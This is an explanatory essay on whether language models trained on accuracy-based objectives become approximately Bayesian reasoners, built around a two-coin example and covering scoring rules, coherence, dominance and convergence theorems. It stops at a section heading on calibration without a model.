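# Does training AI systems to track truth make them approximately Bayesian reasoners?

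## What do "tracking truth" and "reasoning like a Bayesian" mean?

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strongly one ought to believe things and how that strength should change with new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 paper contained some of the core ideas. Developers reward AI systems, including language models (neural networks that learn to predict text), for getting things right. Some theorists hold that any sufficiently capable learner trained this way must come to approximate a Bayesian reasoner. But "getting things right" and "approximate a Bayesian reasoner" can each mean several things, and evidence for the claim in one sense may not support it in another.

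### Two coins

Suppose a drawer holds two coins that look alike. One is fair and the other lands heads 80% of the time. Anna takes one at random. Her credence that she holds the biased coin is her degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Before any flips, it is 0.5. Statisticians call a credence held before seeing the evidence a prior.

She flips the coin three times and gets three heads. The biased coin does that with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, the fair coin with probability 0.125. These two numbers, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, which gives the posterior, the credence after the evidence:

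P(biased | three heads) = (0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.125) = 0.256 / 0.3185 ≈ 0.80

Anna can also do the calculation one flip at a time. Each head multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so three heads raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.62, then 0.72, then 0.80. If a fourth flip came up tails, it would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and bring her credence back to 0.62. The order of the flips doesn't affect her final credence, because multiplying the same factors in any order gives the same product. Statisticians call observations like these exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged.

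Bayes' rule is a theorem about probabilities held at one moment. A rule for learning requires a further norm, conditionalization, under which someone who learns E sets their new credence in H to their old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two steps. The reasoner sets the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. Anna began with sixteen possibilities, two coins times eight sequences of heads and tails. Three heads rule out fourteen of them. The remaining two had credences 0.256 and 0.0625, and dividing both by their sum gives 0.80 and 0.20 while keeping their ratio the same.

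To predict the next flip, she averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by its posterior. This average, called the posterior predictive, is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5, or about 0.74.

Another Bayesian could correctly reach a different forecast from the same three heads. If Anna had known nothing about the drawer and had spread her prior evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1, her forecast after r heads in n flips would be (r + 1)/(n + 2). Three heads in three flips would then give 4/5 instead of 0.74. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses this formula as its worked example. Philosophers disagree about which priors are permissible, and subjective Bayesians allow any that obey the probability axioms. Anyone testing a machine can therefore define "the Bayesian answer" only relative to a prior and a set of likelihoods.

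### Scoring a forecast

Judging whether a system tracks truth requires a measure of how close its credences are to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that many philosophers start from what James M. Joyce called gradational accuracy, the idea that a credence in a statement is better the closer it is to 1 if the statement is true, or to 0 if it is false.

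Statisticians measure the same thing with scoring rules, which take a stated probability p and the actual outcome y and return a penalty. The Brier score is the squared distance (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Log loss is also the usual objective in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting a probability distribution to data.

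Both rules are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. If an event's true chance is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has a log loss of 0.36 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) when the event happens and 1.20 when it does not, which averages to 0.61. A forecaster who reports 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11 when the event happens but 2.30 when it does not, which averages to 0.76.

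| Reported probability (true chance 0.7) | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For contrast, the last column shows absolute loss, which is the distance between the report and the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, lists it alongside the other two. Under absolute loss, our forecaster does best by claiming certainty, so a developer who trained a system on it would be training the system to exaggerate its confidence.

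Propriety determines which forecast has the best expected score, but little else. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If the true chance is 0.9, the Brier score ranks a report of 0.995 above one of 0.75 (an expected penalty of 0.099 against 0.1125), while log loss ranks 0.75 higher (0.40 against 0.53) because it penalizes near-certainty so heavily when it is wrong. The penalty also depends only on the stated number and the outcome, so a forecaster who copied 0.74 from a sheet of paper gets the same penalty as Anna. Any argument from accurate forecasts to Bayesian reasoning therefore needs some further reason to think that such reasoning produced the forecasts.

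### Calibration and coherence

A forecaster is calibrated if the statements to which she gives probability p turn out true in a share p of cases. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a fairly weak requirement. Dawid points out that someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is also calibrated, though such forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

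Credences are coherent when they fit together as the probability axioms require: no credence is negative, a tautology gets 1, and the credence that either of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The traditional way to expose a violation is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone has credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. She will therefore pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 either way.

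A forecaster can be calibrated and still be incoherent. Suppose a town has equal numbers of low-barometer and high-barometer days, and it rains on 80% of the low days and 20% of the high ones, so it rains on half of all days. When asked "Will it rain?", the town's forecaster checks the barometer and answers 0.8 or 0.2. When asked "Will it stay dry?", he ignores the barometer and answers 0.5. All his answers are calibrated, since the statements he rates at 0.8 come true 80% of the time, those he rates at 0.5 come true half the time, and those he rates at 0.2 come true 20% of the time. But on a low-barometer day his credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.3, so a bookmaker could sell him a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.30 and pay out only $1. Something like this could happen with language models, because people ask them the same question in many different wordings.

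More surprisingly, a forecaster can follow Bayes' rule and still be miscalibrated. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who updates as the outcomes come in must give probability one to her own eventual calibration, but she can be wrong. Suppose the drawer actually held a third coin, which lands heads 65% of the time, and Anna drew that one. She still considers only "fair" and "80% heads". In a typical hundred flips, 65 heads and 35 tails multiply her odds on the biased coin by 1.6⁶⁵ × 0.4³⁵, or about 0.22, so in the long run she becomes all but certain that the coin is fair. She then forecasts 0.5 for a coin that comes up heads 65% of the time. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step, but her hypotheses don't include the true coin. Dawid also shows that if the forecaster's model includes the true distribution, and her prior excludes none of the model's possibilities, then her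 forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated.

### Four grades of "approximately Bayesian"

People who call a system approximately Bayesian may mean that it has any of four properties, listed here roughly in order of how demanding they are.

The weakest is coherence at one time, though it is not obvious what counts as one time for a language model. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for the probabilities of related events, sometimes in separate chats and sometimes all in one, and found far more Dutch books across chats than within them. Whether we call such a model coherent depends on whether we attribute the beliefs to the model or to each conversation.

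The next standard is updating that matches Bayes' rule. To test for it, a researcher must decide whose prior and likelihoods to use. In one test, Filbry and colleagues supplied both, which fixed the correct posterior independently of the model. In another, a game of twenty questions about animals, they built the reference posterior from the model's own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. A model with poor judgment about animals could still pass the second kind of test, because it measures only whether the model's beliefs are consistent over time.

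Philosophers' norms for credences don't require any particular method of computing them. Conditionalization, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, requires only that credences change "as if" the reasoner had followed the procedure. For example, a printed table could have 2,047 rows, one for each sequence of zero to ten coin flips, and give the correct chance of heads on the next flip beside each sequence. Someone who reads off the right row updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, even though nothing in the table is a prior or a likelihood.

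A stronger claim is therefore that the system internally represents priors and posteriors. Researchers test this with probes, simple statistical models fitted to a network's internal values to recover some quantity from them. Successful decoding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the posterior can sometimes be calculated from the forecast alone. In the two-coin case, the forecast of 0.74 is 0.5 plus 0.3 times the posterior of 0.80, so a probe could recover the posterior even from the printed table.

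The most demanding property is that the system uses those representations to reach its output. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, set out a similar hierarchy of properties for models that recommend flights to a user whose tastes they must infer. In a model trained on the users' true choices, they could decode beliefs that resembled the ideal Bayesian's. But when they overwrote those beliefs with others, the recommendations matched the new beliefs at a rate close to chance, so the model was apparently reaching its answer in some other way.

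The disputes can also be sorted by which of these properties they concern. The classical arguments for Bayesianism concern coherence and updating, as do the arguments for accurate methods that don't use Bayes' rule and the experiments that ask a language model for probabilities and check its replies. Only studies that look inside the network or intervene on it bear on representation and use.

### Where a model can update

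A language model can take account of Anna's three heads in its weights, its activations or its written reasoning. The weights are the network's stored parameters. During training, gradient descent changes them in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on some examples, and after training they normally stay fixed. The activations are temporary values that the network computes as it reads a prompt. If someone types "heads, heads, heads" and asks for the chance of another, a model that answers without written reasoning has to adjust for the heads in its activations, which researchers call in-context learning. The model can also write out its reasoning and divide 0.256 by 0.3185, or write a short program that does the division.

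Success in one of these places implies little about the rest. Gradient descent might use training examples in an un-Bayesian way and still produce a network whose activations do the right calculation. A model whose immediate answer is wrong may get the correct 0.80 if it can write out the formula first. Filbry and colleagues tested some of the same models with and without written reasoning. None of the models they tried updated accurately without it. When allowed to reason in writing, the newer models came close to the exact posterior on problems with a closed-form solution. On harder problems, the one model they gave a Python environment did well by writing a simulation.

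The question of whether gradient descent treats evidence as Bayes' rule does is about a model's weights. Two other topics are about its activations: whether the model learns from examples in its prompt as a Bayesian would, and the theory that minimising prediction error produces a network that computes posteriors. Studies of the probabilities that models state often mix activations with written reasoning, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was allowed to write out its reasoning.

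### What the training rewards

Four different training signals are called truth-tracking, and the two coins help distinguish them. Suppose developers have records of many thousands of repetitions of Anna's experiment and want to train a model on them.

- With log loss on text, the model reads each record and predicts the next symbol. After three heads the best prediction is 0.74 for another head, provided the records are honest. On ordinary text the target is what people wrote, which is not always what is so.
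- With correct answers, often called oracle training, the target is the coin that Anna really held. Among runs that begin with three heads, the label reads "biased" in about 80% of cases and "fair" in the rest.
- With scored forecasts, the model states a probability, the event happens or fails to happen, and a proper scoring rule sets the reward. A forecast of 0.74 costs 0.30 nats if the fourth flip is heads and 1.35 if it is tails.
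- With a Bayesian posterior as the target, the label after three heads is 0.80 every time, whichever coin it was. A close relative, Bayesian teaching, uses the answers that an ideal Bayesian would give on the evidence so far.

Under oracle training, the model's best output depends on how developers grade it. If they apply log loss to its probabilities for the two labels, its best response after three heads is to put 0.80 on "biased". If they ask for a single answer and mark it right or wrong, the best policy is to say "biased" every time, which is right in 80% of cases. Saying "biased" at random in only 80% of cases would be right just 68% of the time. The output then no longer shows the model's credence, much as under absolute loss.

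A posterior target avoids the noise in individual labels, but computing it requires a known prior and known likelihoods. Both are available for the coins and the artificial flight task, but most questions people ask a language model come with neither. For the coins, oracle labels under log loss and posterior targets lead to the same ideal answer of 0.80, so any difference between models trained on the two would have to come from limited data, limited networks or the path that training took. The flight experiments are a less clean comparison, because the Bayesian target there was a single recommended flight and not a probability. But Tsvilodub and colleagues held the starting model, the task and the fine-tuning procedure fixed and varied only the training signal, and the model trained on the users' true choices was less Bayesian than the one trained on the Bayesian target.

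## Why might anything that tracks truth have to be roughly Bayesian?

The idea that a reasoner must be roughly Bayesian to be accurate is older than language models. Its supporters appeal to the physics of information, the effects of optimisation, and theorems that philosophers and statisticians proved with human reasoners in mind. Some of these theorems fit a trained network better than a person, while others hardly apply to a network.

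### The argument from thermodynamics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays popularised Bayesian ideas of rationality, made the broadest version of the claim in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008). He starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A mind that knows something about its surroundings has mutual information with them, and this information is a physical resource. Someone who knew where the molecules of a gas were and how fast they were moving could use that knowledge to turn the gas's heat into work. A mind that came to match the world without any contact with it would gain this resource from nothing, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Yudkowsky compares forming true beliefs without evidence to a glass of hot water spontaneously turning into ice cubes and electricity.

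Suppose a mind starts with no information about some part of its environment and later has ten bits, enough to pick out one possibility in 1,024. In between, it must have encountered evidence and updated on at least some of it in the direction that Bayes' rule prescribes. Yudkowsky concludes that the mind must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian". He says the same of every part of a thought process that helps to find the truth, including methods that don't look Bayesian.

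The part about needing evidence is correct. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing evidence cannot extract more information about the world than the evidence contains. One flip of Anna's coin carries on average about 0.07 bits of information about which coin she holds, and thinking longer about the result cannot increase that amount.

The second law can't explain why beliefs should move in the right direction. Suppose Anna believes a coin is biased after seeing a head and fair after seeing a tail, while her brother believes the reverse. She is right 65% of the time and he is right 35% of the time, yet their beliefs have exactly the same mutual information with the coin, because swapping two labels destroys no information. Anna's rule does move in the right direction, but it has only two verdicts and no credences, so even a very crude reasoner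 can be "vaguely Bayesian" in this sense.

The argument also leaves open where the Bayesian process takes place. A newborn animal may fear snakes without having met one, because natural selection acted on its ancestors. Likewise, a language model's true beliefs might come entirely from gradient descent, in which case they would not show that the finished network updates sensibly on anything in its prompt.

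When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Searching for Bayes-Structure*, reopened discussion of the essay, a commenter called Shmi objected that the claim might be empty. If "vaguely Bayesian" just means extrapolating from experience without doing any calculations, then every successful mind does it. Shmi asked what else it meant, and nobody in the thread explained. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the complaint in the original essay, where he wrote that calling a form of cognition Bayesian is only a password, or at best a hint, for someone who can't see how it is Bayesian. His claim is therefore a reasonable guide to research, but it can't yet be used to predict anything about a particular system.

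### What optimisation removes

A more definite argument is that incoherence can expose an agent to guaranteed losses. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a taxi to a city she prefers to the one she is in. Starting in Berkeley, she is back there after three rides and $150 poorer. Similarly, someone with incoherent credences can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

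According to the article, strong optimisation tends to remove behaviour like this whether or not anyone cares about rationality. The agent may notice that it is wasting money, its programmers may notice, or a reinforcement learning algorithm may favour policies that waste less. The predicted result is that people can't foresee any specific, large incoherence in the agent, because the agent can easily remove any incoherence that people can easily predict.

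Perfect coherence would take too much computation. Suppose A is a theorem and B is a lemma that helps to prove it. An agent may give A a lower probability when asked about it alone than it gives to A and B together, because mentioning B suggests a proof. That breaks the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but the agent would have to search for lemmas every time to avoid it. Arbital also lists some loopholes in the argument for coherence. An incoherence may do the agent no damage, the kind of optimisation used may miss it, or developers may build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power. The article advises against making an AI's safety depend on its becoming coherent.

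For language models, the first two loopholes are large. A standard language model's last step rescales its outputs so that the probabilities of all possible next symbols sum to 1, which makes any single prediction coherent. But pretraining scores each prediction separately. No term in the loss compares the answer to "Will it rain?" in one document with the answer to "Will it stay dry?" in another. If both questions are common in the training data and the recorded outcomes are accurate, a model that learns to answer each one well will also give answers that agree. But training penalises incoherence only where it raises the loss on the training data, so if one of the questions is rare, a disagreement receives almost no penalty. This would explain why Filbry and colleagues found far more Dutch books across chats than within them, though their finding could have other causes.

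### Accuracy dominance

Dutch books show that incoherence can cost money, but one might ask what is wrong with incoherence for someone who never bets. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) argued that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth, whatever the truth is.

Take someone with credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, and add up the Brier penalties on the two statements. If A is true the total is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41, and if A is false it is 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would have done better in both cases:

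| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A graph with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other shows why this works. The truth is either the point (1, 0) or the point (0, 1), the coherent credences form the straight line between them, and the Brier penalty is the squared distance to the truth. A perpendicular from (0.6, 0.5) meets the line at (0.55, 0.45). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to both ends of the line by the squared length of the perpendicular, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Not every coherent pair will do, as the last row of the table shows. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) instead would make the credences less accurate if A is true.

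Joyce's proof relied on six axioms about how to measure distance from the truth. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argued that two of them are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Later proofs need weaker assumptions, and the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that the score be continuous and strictly proper. Then, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible state of the world, and no set scores better than a coherent one in every state. Philosophers still argue about whether a measure of accuracy must have these properties, but the developers of a trained system decide whether its score has them when they choose the loss.

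The theorem shows that better credences exist, but not that training will find them or even move towards them. The encyclopedia describes a case from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. The coherent credences that beat hers however the coin lands all put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57. Easwaran and Fitelson object that adopting any of these would mean abandoning the one credence that matches her evidence. A system trained on many flips of this coin would avoid this problem by learning 0.7 and 0.3. Those credences have an average penalty of 0.42, compared with 0.51 for hers and about 0.47 for 0.55 and 0.45. They don't dominate hers, since they do much worse when the coin lands tails (0.98 against 0.65). The system becomes coherent because a proper score pulls each of its answers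 towards the true frequency, not because its earlier credences were dominated.

The argument also assumes that forecasts don't influence the events being forecast. Philosophers have imagined a mind-reader who makes X true if someone's credences are exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, and who otherwise arranges for her to be wrong. Those credences are incoherent, but their penalty is 0.05, while any coherent credences get a penalty of at least 0.5. Pretraining meets the assumption because a model can't change the archived text it learns from. The assumption could fail if developers reward a system for public forecasts that people then act on.

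### Plans for updating

Someone could have coherent credences at every moment and still change them for no reason. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) addressed this by comparing updating plans, each of which assigns a set of credences to each piece of evidence that might arrive. They proved that, if accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, the plan with the best expected accuracy by the agent's own prior is to conditionalize.

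Anna is about to flip her coin once. Her credence that it is biased is 0.5, so her credence in heads is 0.65. If she plans to conditionalize, her credence that the coin is biased will move to 0.62 after a head and 0.29 after a tail. She expects that plan to give her a Brier penalty of 0.225 on whether the coin is biased. If she plans to ignore the flip, she expects a penalty of 0.25. If she plans to jump to 0.9 after a head and 0.1 after a tail, she expects a penalty of 0.29, which is worse than ignoring the flip.

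The proof considers each possible piece of evidence separately. Within the cases where evidence E arrives, the agent's prior assigns each hypothesis its old probability given E. Because the score is strictly proper, those probabilities are the best credences to plan for E. The same holds for every other piece of evidence, so the best overall plan is to adopt the old probabilities given whatever evidence arrives.

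In one respect the theorem suits a trained network better than a person, because people often fail to follow their plans. A network with fixed weights is a complete plan, since the weights determine its output distribution for every possible prompt in advance. Training also minimises an average loss, as the theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow got a different updating rule when they replaced the plain average with a risk-sensitive formula.

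But Greaves and Wallace average over the agent's own prior, while training averages over the training data. If Anna is wrong about what is in the drawer, conditionalizing is still the best plan according to her prior, but it may work poorly. For a network, the plan with the lowest training loss is to conditionalize the distribution that generated the data, regardless of the network's initial predictions. Whether training gets a network to that plan depends on the network and on the theorem about trained predictors.

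The proof also requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. This condition fails more often than one might think. Suppose Anna is on a game show with a car behind one of three doors, and she picks door 1. The host always opens another door with no car behind it, choosing at random if he has a choice. He opens door 3. The facts she might have learned, "no car behind door 2" and "no car behind door 3", can both be true. If she conditionalizes on "no car behind door 3", she gives doors 1 and 2 a credence of 1/2 each. If she conditionalizes on the host's having opened door 3, she gives door 2 a credence of 2/3, which is correct. Miriam Schoenfield proved more generally that, without a partition, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the fact that one received the evidence. J. Dmitri Gallow worries that this plan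 isn't really available to someone who can't be sure what evidence she received.

Like the host, people who write prompts choose what to reveal. If a user types in only the heads from a longer run of flips, a model that treats them as the whole run will be too confident that the coin is biased, even if it applies Bayes' rule exactly to the prompt. A model can learn to allow for this selection only if its training data contain records that people selected in similar ways.

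Briggs and Pettigrew (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, avoided relying on the agent's own expectations. They scored a prior and an updating plan together, adding the penalty before the evidence to the penalty after it. If the plan doesn't conditionalize the prior, some other prior and plan together have a lower total penalty in every possible state of the world.

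For example, a key is in one of three boxes, and someone is about to check whether it is in box 3. Ben has credence 1/3 in each box. He should plan to split his credence evenly between boxes 1 and 2 if box 3 turns out to be empty, but he plans to put 0.8 on box 1 and 0.2 on box 2. Clara starts with 0.42, 0.21 and 0.37, and she plans to conditionalize, which means 2/3 on box 1 and 1/3 on box 2 if box 3 is empty. Both plan to be certain of box 3 if the key is there. Their total Brier penalties over the three statements, before and after the check, are:

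| Where the key is | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.747 | 0.740 |
| Box 2 | 1.947 | 1.826 |
| Box 3 | 0.667 | 0.617 |

Clara does better than Ben wherever the key is. She also has a different prior, so the result gives Ben a reason to make his prior and his plan fit together, which he could do by changing either one.

The argument depends on adding the scores of the credences before and after the check. If only the credences after the check were scored, nothing would dominate Ben's plan, because it is what a person with a prior in favour of box 1 ought to do. In pretraining, the loss includes predictions at every point in a document, before and after each piece of evidence, so it comes close to the sum that Briggs and Pettigrew use. Fine-tuning that scores only a final answer leaves out the score from before the evidence. A model trained this way could give final answers that fit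 one prior but report a different prior when asked before it sees any evidence.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Statisticians have their own dominance argument, which compares whole procedures. A decision rule takes in data and returns an estimate or an action. Its risk in a given state of the world is its average loss there. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in some. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proved the first complete class theorems. They show that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule either minimises average risk for some prior over the states or is a limit of rules that do.

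The case of Anna's two coins shows where the prior comes from. Each rule can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its risk when the coin is fair on one axis and its risk when the coin is biased on the other. Picking between two rules at random gives a rule on the straight line between their points, so the points form a convex region. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge, where neither risk can be lowered without raising the other. A straight line can touch the region at that point without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives the prior odds for which the rule is optimal.

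With finitely many states, the main further condition is that the region includes its own edge. With infinitely many, the theorems typically require the set of possible parameter values to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the loss to be convex, according to *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025), a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky also had in mind open-ended problems such as finding a new law of physics, and the post expresses doubt that the theorems have much force there. It still describes them as the best argument that Bayesians have.

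Its weakness is that admissibility is easy to achieve. Suppose a rule estimates a coin's chance of heads as 0.5 whatever the data. If the true chance is 0.8, the rule's squared error is 0.09, while the observed share of heads in a hundred flips has an average squared error of 0.0016. The constant rule is still admissible, because it has no error when the coin is fair, and any rule that matched it there would have to estimate 0.5 after every possible sequence of flips. It is also Bayes-optimal for someone whose prior puts all its weight on a fair coin, so a system can be Bayesian in Wald's sense without learning anything from the data.

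Training on varied coins would eliminate the constant rule, because its average loss is high. But that depends on the developers choosing varied coins, which amounts to choosing a prior. The theorem applies to dogmatic priors as well as good ones, and it gives no reason to think that a network stores its prior anywhere.

### Is the ideal the right kind of thing?

In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts Bayesian statistics but rejects the view that an ideal Bayesian is the standard by which to understand lesser reasoners. He asks the reader to imagine Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical machine, as a lookup table containing the best action for every sequence of inputs over the next million years. Blockhead would behave perfectly, but studying it would teach nobody about thinking, because it doesn't think.

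Ngo thinks that the ideal Bayesian has the same defect. To be sure of including the true hypothesis, it must consider every way the universe could be, which in practice means listing all possible computer programs. To update, it must work out how each of those universes would have unfolded up to the moment of the evidence. A real reasoner spends its effort on tasks the ideal Bayesian never has to do, such as thinking of new hypotheses and working out the consequences of what it already knows. In a dialogue by Ngo, the literal-minded Alice tries to become more Bayesian by refusing to update on old evidence and by entertaining as many sceptical hypotheses as she can. Her friend Bob appeals to common sense to talk her out of each idea.

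One commenter replied that the same reasoning would also rule out thermodynamics and the standard analysis of algorithms, which both use infinite limits to study finite systems. Another compared the ideal Bayesian to the Carnot engine, the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines. The equations don't improve an engine by themselves, but a good engine designer knows them. Ngo admitted that he had no general rule for telling useful idealisations from useless ones. He maintained that when experiments on intelligence have not validated any abstraction, people tend to overrate the one that comes with proofs. He also agreed with one reader that he had not properly rebutted Yudkowsky's claim that approximations work to the extent that they match the ideal calculation.

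Blockhead is a much larger version of the printed table of coin flips. Ngo's argument is strongest against claims about what goes on inside a system, and it gives little reason to doubt that a well-trained model's answers would match Bayes' rule on problems small enough to calculate. For problems where no machine could calculate the Bayesian answer, "approximately Bayesian" needs another definition, which the theorems don't provide.

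*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* raises a different objection, that the theorems cover only fully coherent agents, so a nearly coherent system gets none of the guarantees. One reader replied in the discussion that even deciding which properties a good method should have takes initial intuitions and accumulated experience, and so has a Bayesian structure. This reply stretches the word "Bayesian" in the way Shmi complained about.

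A better reply, at least for credences at one time, is that a nearly coherent system is nearly as accurate as the coherent one that dominates it. If the credences in A and not-A add up to 1 + d, the dominating pair lowers the Brier penalty by d²/2, which is 0.005 when they add up to 1.1 and 0.00005 when they add up to 1.01. But this also means that the smaller the remaining incoherence, the less training rewards removing it.

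Small errors matter more in updating, because they can multiply. Suppose a system applies Bayes' rule to a long series of observations but overstates the odds in favour of one hypothesis by 5% each time. After a hundred observations, its odds are too high by a factor of about 130. So a model that is close to the right posterior after three coin flips may be far from it after three hundred.

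## Can a system track truth without following Bayes' rule?

The arguments for conditionalization favor it over other plans for updating, but they don't show that someone who conditionalizes will ever reach the truth. Statisticians have proved that conditionalizing leads to the truth under certain conditions. Some rival methods still work when those conditions fail, and others suit reasoners who can't do the Bayesian calculation.

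### What Bayesian updating guarantees

Joseph Doob published the basic convergence theorem in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. Suppose that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the reasoner's prior, that each hypothesis specifies a different distribution, and that the observations are independent draws from the distribution specified by the true one. Then, with probability one, the reasoner's posterior concentrates around the true hypothesis as the data accumulate.

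The two coins show how the proof works. Before a flip, Anna's credence that her coin is biased is 0.5. It rises to 0.615 after a head, which she expects with probability 0.65, and falls to 0.286 after a tail. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 again. Mathematicians call a quantity that doesn't move on average a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must eventually settle. In an endless run of flips, the share of heads would reveal which coin she holds, so her credence must settle at 1 if the coin is biased and at 0 if it is fair.

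The theorem's weak point is that "with probability one" refers to the reasoner's own probabilities. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an extreme case. If an agent's prior puts all its weight on the value zero, so does every posterior, and the agent never learns any other value. The theorem still holds, because the prior gave all other values a total probability of zero. For the same reason, the theorem gives Anna no guarantee if she has drawn the 65% coin.

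Miller agrees that the theorem is of little use with a badly chosen prior. But if finitely many numbers describe the unknown quantity, a statistician can choose a prior that spreads over all their possible values, and then the set of exceptions has zero volume. Even so, the theorem doesn't show whether any particular value is an exception.

The guarantee gets much weaker when the unknown is something like the whole shape of a distribution, which no finite list of numbers can describe. David Freedman showed in 1963 that the exceptions can then form a very large set, even under a prior that looks sensible. Statisticians turned to such problems after Thomas Ferguson's 1973 work made it practical to apply Bayesian inference to them, according to *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025). In 1986 Freedman and Persi Diaconis found failures in an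 ordinary task, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. With some natural-looking priors, the posterior never converges on the right centre, however much data arrives.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) reports that such examples convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for these problems, but argues that they showed only that a condition was missing. Lorraine Schwartz supplied one in 1965. The prior must give some probability to hypotheses whose expected log loss is arbitrarily close to that of the truth, and it must be possible to test the truth against distant alternatives. A prior can give probability to hypotheses near the truth in a looser sense and still fail Schwartz's condition, for example if all those hypotheses make some rare outcome far too improbable.

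A second classic theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, concerns when two reasoners come to agree. It requires that the first reasoner give probability zero to any event to which the second gives probability zero, a condition called absolute continuity. The first reasoner must then be certain, with probability one, that their forecasts for the entire future will converge as they see the same data. If Anna starts with credence 0.5 that the coin is the biased one and a friend starts with 0.01, the ratio between their odds stays at 99 forever. But after a typical hundred flips of the biased coin, both are within a millionth of certainty, so their forecasts are nearly identical.

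*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to a Bayesian who gives some positive credence to the true process. Her forecasts must converge to the true probabilities, even for claims such as "all ravens are black" that no finite set of observations could settle. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary as well as sufficient, and it can fail in simple cases. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair and another spreads her prior evenly over every possible bias. If the coin is fair, their forecasts for the next flip will converge. But the first person gives probability one to the long-run share of heads being exactly one half, the second gives it probability zero, and no run of flips will change either number. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that the theorem, on its Bayesian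 reading, concerns only what a Bayesian believes will happen.

### Calibration without a model

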